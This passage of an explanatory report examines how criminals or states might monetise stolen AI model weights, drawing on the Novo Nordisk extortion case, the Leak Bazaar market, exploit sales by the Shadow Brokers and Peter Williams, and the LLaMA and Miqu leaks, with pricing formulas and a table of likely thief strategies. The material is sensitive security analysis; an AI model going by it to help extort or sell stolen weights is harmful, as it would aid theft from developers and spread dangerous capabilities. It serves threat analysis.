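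The partners could also run the model on hijacked machines. According to IT之家, Hultquist expects that as more large firms run custom models on their own AI servers, those servers will become targets because their computing power is so valuable. Hijacking them would save the partners the rent, but the thief would still depend on whoever controlled the hijacked machines.

### Drug models that the thieves could not understand

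Mandiant worked on several cases of extortion over stolen AI property between April and June 2026. In one, according to SiliconANGLE, thieves took drug research and a proprietary model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless it paid. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that the victims of these operations included technology, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. Neither article names the healthcare company or reports whether it paid.

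The description would fit Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, so treating them as separate cases could count one case twice. In June 2026 a group called FulcrumSec demanded $25 million from the company. It claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes of data, including 33 trained models and 75 datasets from Novo's accounts on Hugging Face. This AI material made up 1.06 terabytes of that, according to Information Age.

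Novo confirmed a break-in and the exposure of some clinical and personal data. It has neither confirmed nor denied the claims about AI, according to *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026).

The models were research tools, not competitors to Claude or GPT. FulcrumSec released three as samples, which it described as a chemical language model, a model for cell images and a model combining data on chemicals and peptides. Its inventory also lists a 16.7 GB file for a model that handles text, images and genetic data. At 16 bits per weight, the file would hold about eight billion weights, which would fit on a good gaming graphics card.

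The thieves could probably have run these models, but they did not know what to do with them. They wrote that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads" and that they would need to consult experts. A gang with a stolen chatbot would not have this problem, because anyone can ask it a question. The Novo case is useful evidence about how thieves try to make money from models, but it provides little evidence about whether they could run a much larger one.

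After Novo Nordisk refused to pay, FulcrumSec said it was exploring private sales of some of the data, according to TechNadu's *Hackers Claim 1TB Data Theft from Wegovy and Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk*. Claims Journal's *Hacking Group Claims Major Hack of Novo Nordisk And Attempted Extortion* (2026) reports that the group also told Reuters it preferred publishing the data to selling it, because publication would do more to discourage future victims from refusing to pay.

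The group later published what it said were the other 30 models and 70 datasets. Microscope images made up almost half of the release by volume, at 494 GB according to TechRepublic's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand*. FulcrumSec claimed that Chinese buyers had shown a good deal of interest. According to Paubox, the group said it published the data because it did not want a Chinese laboratory to "skip a decade of R&D for a few million dollars".

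Nobody outside FulcrumSec can check whether it received any serious offers, and a gang that failed to find a buyer would have reason to claim it had turned one down. But even by FulcrumSec's account, private buyers would have paid only a small fraction of the ransom.

### What the developer would be paying for

The developer whose weights were stolen can check them more easily than any other buyer. Novo's representatives asked FulcrumSec for specific files that only the company would know about, which showed the thieves whom they were dealing with and let Novo test what the thieves had. An AI developer could ask for a short stretch of one weight file and compare it with its own copy. It would know within seconds whether the thief's copy was real, without using a GPU.

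The thief might then use AI to argue for a high price. According to Lawfare, FulcrumSec uses AI to analyse stolen data so it can tell victims exactly what it has and why the ransom is so high.

However, payment buys only a promise. When British police and their partners broke into the systems of the ransomware group LockBit, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete, according to Will Lyne of London's Metropolitan Police in The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*. A developer that considered only its own losses could work out the most it should pay like this:

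highest sensible ransom = harm from exposure × (chance of exposure if it refuses − chance of exposure if it pays)

Suppose, as an invented example, that exposure would cost the developer $200 million, and that the chance of exposure is 90% if the developer refuses to pay and 60% if it pays. The developer should then pay no more than $60 million. If the thief is just as likely to sell the weights after being paid, the developer should pay nothing. FulcrumSec wants a reputation for publishing because each leak makes the next victim think exposure is more likely if it refuses. A gang has much more difficulty convincing victims that payment will prevent exposure, because it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy.

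A gang's promise to withhold the weights might be worth something even if it lasted only a few months. Open-weight models catch up within months, so paying for a short delay might prevent much of the harm. But payment would encourage further thefts, and an American company that paid a gang under sanctions could be breaking the law. A developer that thought the model was dangerous would also have to tell its government fairly quickly, and the government might object to a payment.

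### Why other buyers would hesitate

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers of information do not know what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Criminals can often get round this problem. A buyer can test a stolen password by logging in, and a seller of customer records can show a few hundred lines as a sample.

Stolen weights are hard for a buyer to test. To confirm that a model is complete and works, the buyer needs all the files, enough GPUs to load them and possibly unpublished code. A small sample might show that the files came from some trained model, but not that the seller has the rest.

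A seller could let buyers question the model, but would have to run it to do so. Buyers would also have to trust that the answers came from the stolen copy, because the seller could be forwarding their questions to the developer's own service. The seller could not do this with an unreleased model, but buyers would then have no official answers to compare with.

Criminal forums usually deal with mistrust through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery. Leak Bazaar, a platform launched in March 2026 for selling stolen corporate data, also uses escrow. Harper (2026) explains in *Leak Bazaar* that the platform is meant for thieves whose victims have refused to pay. Its operator, who uses the name Snow, offers to remove junk, turn database dumps into spreadsheets and sort the results for different customers, such as traders who want unpublished financial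 reports.

The supplier keeps 70% of the revenue. A buyer can pay full price for an exclusive copy or half price for a non-exclusive one, so shared sales earn the supplier more than an exclusive sale only if there are at least three buyers. Snow has some standing among criminals, with more than 400 forum posts over four years and over 600 positive reactions, according to Sophos' *AI in the underground*.

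Leak Bazaar's main service is sorting stolen data, which a thief of model weights would not need because weight files are already in order. The platform could introduce buyers and arrange escrow, but if the buyer and seller disagreed about whether the model worked, the escrow agent would still need somebody to run it. Snow's categories include research and development, but there is no sign that the platform has sold a model. WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* lists nine known victims and amounts between $7,000 and $100,000.

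Criminals may not bother with such sales at all. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told The Record that ransomware groups rely on attacking many victims and have little reason to study each set of data in depth. He thought a large market would develop only if their present methods stopped working. A gang would have more reason to spend time on a frontier model than on a company's invoices, but it would still have to find an unusual buyer.

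Stolen weights are easy to copy, which makes it harder to keep their price high. Anyone who buys them can recover the cost by reselling them, and each sale creates another possible seller. An exclusive sale protects the buyer only if the thief deletes the original, which the buyer cannot check.

Stolen data often ends up free. Comparitech found that free offers outnumbered paid ones in the leaked-data sections of two hacker forums, Nulled.cr in 2014 and BreachForums in 2022, though by less in 2022. The thief also has to sell quickly. If open-weight models will catch up in four months, a thief who spends two months looking for a buyer has only half the lead left to sell.

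### Would a state pay $100 million?

Banerjee suggested that other countries might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but gave three reasons to doubt that stolen weights would be worth that much: open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind, a buyer could not make money by selling public access, and the weights reveal few of the developer's research secrets.

The argument about open-weight models is the strongest, at least for ordinary criminal buyers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that open-weight models were getting almost as good as frontier ones. Kurtz sells protection against attacks, so he has a reason to make the threat sound serious. But the article also reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models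 with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards. A stolen model would have to be much better than these to attract a buyer who wants help with routine crime.

A few months' lead in hacking ability could still be worth a great deal to a state intelligence agency. In July the best closed models were still far better than Kimi K3 at turning browser flaws into full attacks. Banerjee also made an exception for unreleased models, which he thought could be valuable if they sped up the buyer's own AI research.

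Banerjee's doubt about selling public access does not apply to a state that wants the model for its own agencies, and it may not fully apply to a commercial buyer. A company in a country that American developers don't serve would face less competition from them, though it would still risk lawsuits and sanctions if the developer recognised the stolen model.

The doubt about research secrets is partly right. A commenter on Banerjee's post replied that the weight files might reveal details of the architecture, though Banerjee had already allowed for that. A bigger omission is distillation, in which a buyer would use the stolen model to train its own. The buyer could ask the stolen model as many questions as its hardware allowed, without being banned, and read the intermediate reasoning that developers hide from customers. It could learn a great deal this way without finding out how the original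 developer trained the model.

But a buyer can also distil a model without stealing it. Google reports that private companies around the world frequently try to copy models by querying them, and warns that this speeds up development at a significantly lower cost. A company that can already get much of what it wants this way would need a strong reason to buy stolen weights from a criminal group.

A buyer who wants access to a restricted model may not need the weights either. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner of Contrast Security thought thousands of people probably had access through them. Nobody reported a theft of the weights in that case. A login is less useful than a copy of the model because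 the developer can cancel it, but it is far easier to get and use.

Banerjee also considered that a state might steal a model itself, but did not connect this to the price. A state with that option has a limit on what it should pay a criminal:

highest sensible price = cost of the state's own operation ÷ its chance of success

RAND put the budget for a standard operation by a leading state-sponsored group at up to $10 million. If such an operation had a one-in-four chance of getting the weights, a figure invented here for illustration, the state would expect to spend up to $40 million per successful theft. It should not pay a gang more than that, though it might pay extra to get the model sooner or to avoid blame. Banerjee assumed that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would buy the weights, and these countries are also the most able to steal them. Smaller states might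 be less able to steal a model, but they tend to have fewer GPUs to run it.

A gang's own government might not have to pay the full price. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that Russian intelligence services had given Evil Corp tasks that included cyberattacks and espionage against NATO members. A group that depends on officials to leave it alone would be in a weak position to demand $100 million from them.

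A strong unreleased model could well be worth $100 million to a state. But a criminal seller would probably get much less, because the buyer could not easily check the files and might have other ways to get the model.

### What happened when thieves sold exploits

The closest comparison is the trade in software exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. Exploits are secret and easy to copy, and governments are among the richest buyers.

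In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It published some of the tools as proof, and companies whose products they attacked, including Cisco, soon confirmed that the tools worked. The rest were in an encrypted file, and the group promised the password to the highest bidder. By early October the bids came to less than two bitcoin, then worth about $1,000.

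The Shadow Brokers' auction failed even though the tools were known to be genuine and had been widely covered in the news. Its terms were terrible, since losing bidders would not get their money back, there was no deadline, and nobody could be sure that the group would send the winner the password. Any serious buyer also had to assume that American investigators were watching. The group then tried crowdfunding and direct sales, and in April 2017 it released the password and more of the tools for free.

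Peter Williams, an Australian, had more success. He ran Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for Western governments. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker that resells exploits to customers including the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge later sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

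According to US court documents, Williams sold the first component for $240,000, and the broker agreed to pay more after confirming that it worked and for keeping it updated. He was promised up to $4 million in total and received about $1.3 million, less than 4% of the $35 million that prosecutors said his employer lost. Williams later recognised some of his code being used by a South Korean broker, so the original buyer or a later one had apparently resold it.

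| Thief | Goods | Asking or agreed price | What the thief is known to have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeamPCP | About 450 Mistral repositories | $25,000 | Unknown |
| TeamPCP | About 3,800 GitHub repositories | $95,000 | Unknown |
| FulcrumSec | Novo Nordisk's data, allegedly including 33 models | $25 million ransom | Nothing from Novo, by its own account |
| Shadow Brokers | NSA hacking tools | Highest bid | About $1,000 in the first weeks |
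| Peter Williams | At least eight components of hacking tools | Up to $4 million | About $1.3 million |

Williams had two advantages that most thieves of weights would lack. He sold to a professional broker that regularly bought exploits, had experts to test them and advertised its prices. No publicly known broker posts prices for model weights. Williams could also explain how the tools worked and provide updates, and payment in stages then solved much of the testing problem. A dishonest employee of an AI developer could offer a buyer similar help, including the inference code and perhaps the next version of the model, but an outside gang would usually have only the files.

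An exploit is far easier to test than stolen weights. The buyer can try it on a phone or computer in minutes, while Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the newest GPUs. But an exploit can become useless once somebody fixes the flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND found in 2017 that the secret exploits they studied lasted an average of about seven years before anyone else disclosed the flaw. Stolen weights never stop working, but if free models match them within four to seven months, the buyer has much less time to benefit from the purchase.

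### How quickly others ran leaked weights

A thief who publishes a model gives up any further income from it, but no longer needs to know how to run it. Other people can quickly get it running, as they did after Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu leaked.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. On 3 March somebody posted a link to download the weights on the forum 4chan. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released the first version of llama.cpp, which could run the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook. Within days enthusiasts had it working on a phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version they had trained to follow instructions, at a cost of less than $600. Meta tried to have some download links removed, but the files had already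 spread.

Miqu was usable even faster. An anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face in late January 2024, already compressed and in the format that llama.cpp reads. It had 70 billion weights and the same architecture as Meta's published Llama 2, so anyone with enough memory could run it the same day. Within days, other users had converted it into a standard format for further training. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that the model came from Mistral and said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy to its source.

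LLaMA and Miqu were unusually easy to run. Meta had already published the code for LLaMA, and Miqu needed no new code. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes about 40 GB, which fits on two gaming graphics cards, but K3 has 40 times as many weights. A closed model with an unfamiliar design could take weeks to get running, and lawful hosting companies, which did much of the early work on K3, would be unlikely to help openly with a stolen model.

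Still, only one capable person or team has to reconstruct the model's calculations and publish working code. A gang that could not have done this itself could then download the code, and perhaps a version of the model compressed to run on four Mac Studios. Even the original thief might be unable to run the model until after leaking it, when someone else has published the code.

### Which thief would do what

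Banerjee thought it very unlikely that activists would steal and publish a frontier model, because the leading developers' defences should be too strong for them. He allowed for an exception if AI made attacking much easier than defending.

Recent thefts make a leak of model weights a little more plausible. Mon Guide Finance lists OpenAI employees' computers among the places that TeamPCP's malicious code reached, and two of the group's alleged leading members are in their early twenties. Employees' computers are usually well separated from the servers that hold the weights, but an intruder who reached those servers would need little money or skill to publish the files.

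The table gives a judgement of what each kind of thief would probably do after getting the weights.

| Thief | Most likely choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data-extortion gang | Demand a ransom, then publish if the developer refuses | It already works this way, and the developer can confirm at once that the files are real. |
| Supply-chain thieves such as TeamPCP | Offer the files cheaply on a forum, then publish or give up | They have sold stolen code and credentials before, but have little money and few wealthy contacts. |
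| Rich gang that looks for software flaws | Keep the model private for a few months | One good flaw could earn more than a sale, and secrecy makes it more valuable. |
| Dishonest employee | Sell privately to a buyer linked to a state | The employee can prove the model's origin and may be able to supply code and help. |
| Activist | Publish | Money is not the aim, and publication needs no buyer. |

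A gang might also use the model privately, sell a copy, and only then demand a ransom from the developer. A developer that receives a demand should therefore not assume that the gang has the only stolen copy.

A sale or leak matters most when the thief could not have run the model. Buyers willing to pay a high price probably have the GPUs and engineers to run it, and publishing the weights makes them available to every such group at once. An estimate of the thief's ability to run the model can therefore greatly understate the danger.

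The Shadow Brokers earned very little from the NSA's hacking tools, but one of the exploits they published in April 2017, EternalBlue, helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world the following month. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry. In June the NotPetya attack, which both governments attributed to the Russian military, used the same exploit and caused about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. The developer of a stolen model would have no equivalent fix for copies that other people already had.
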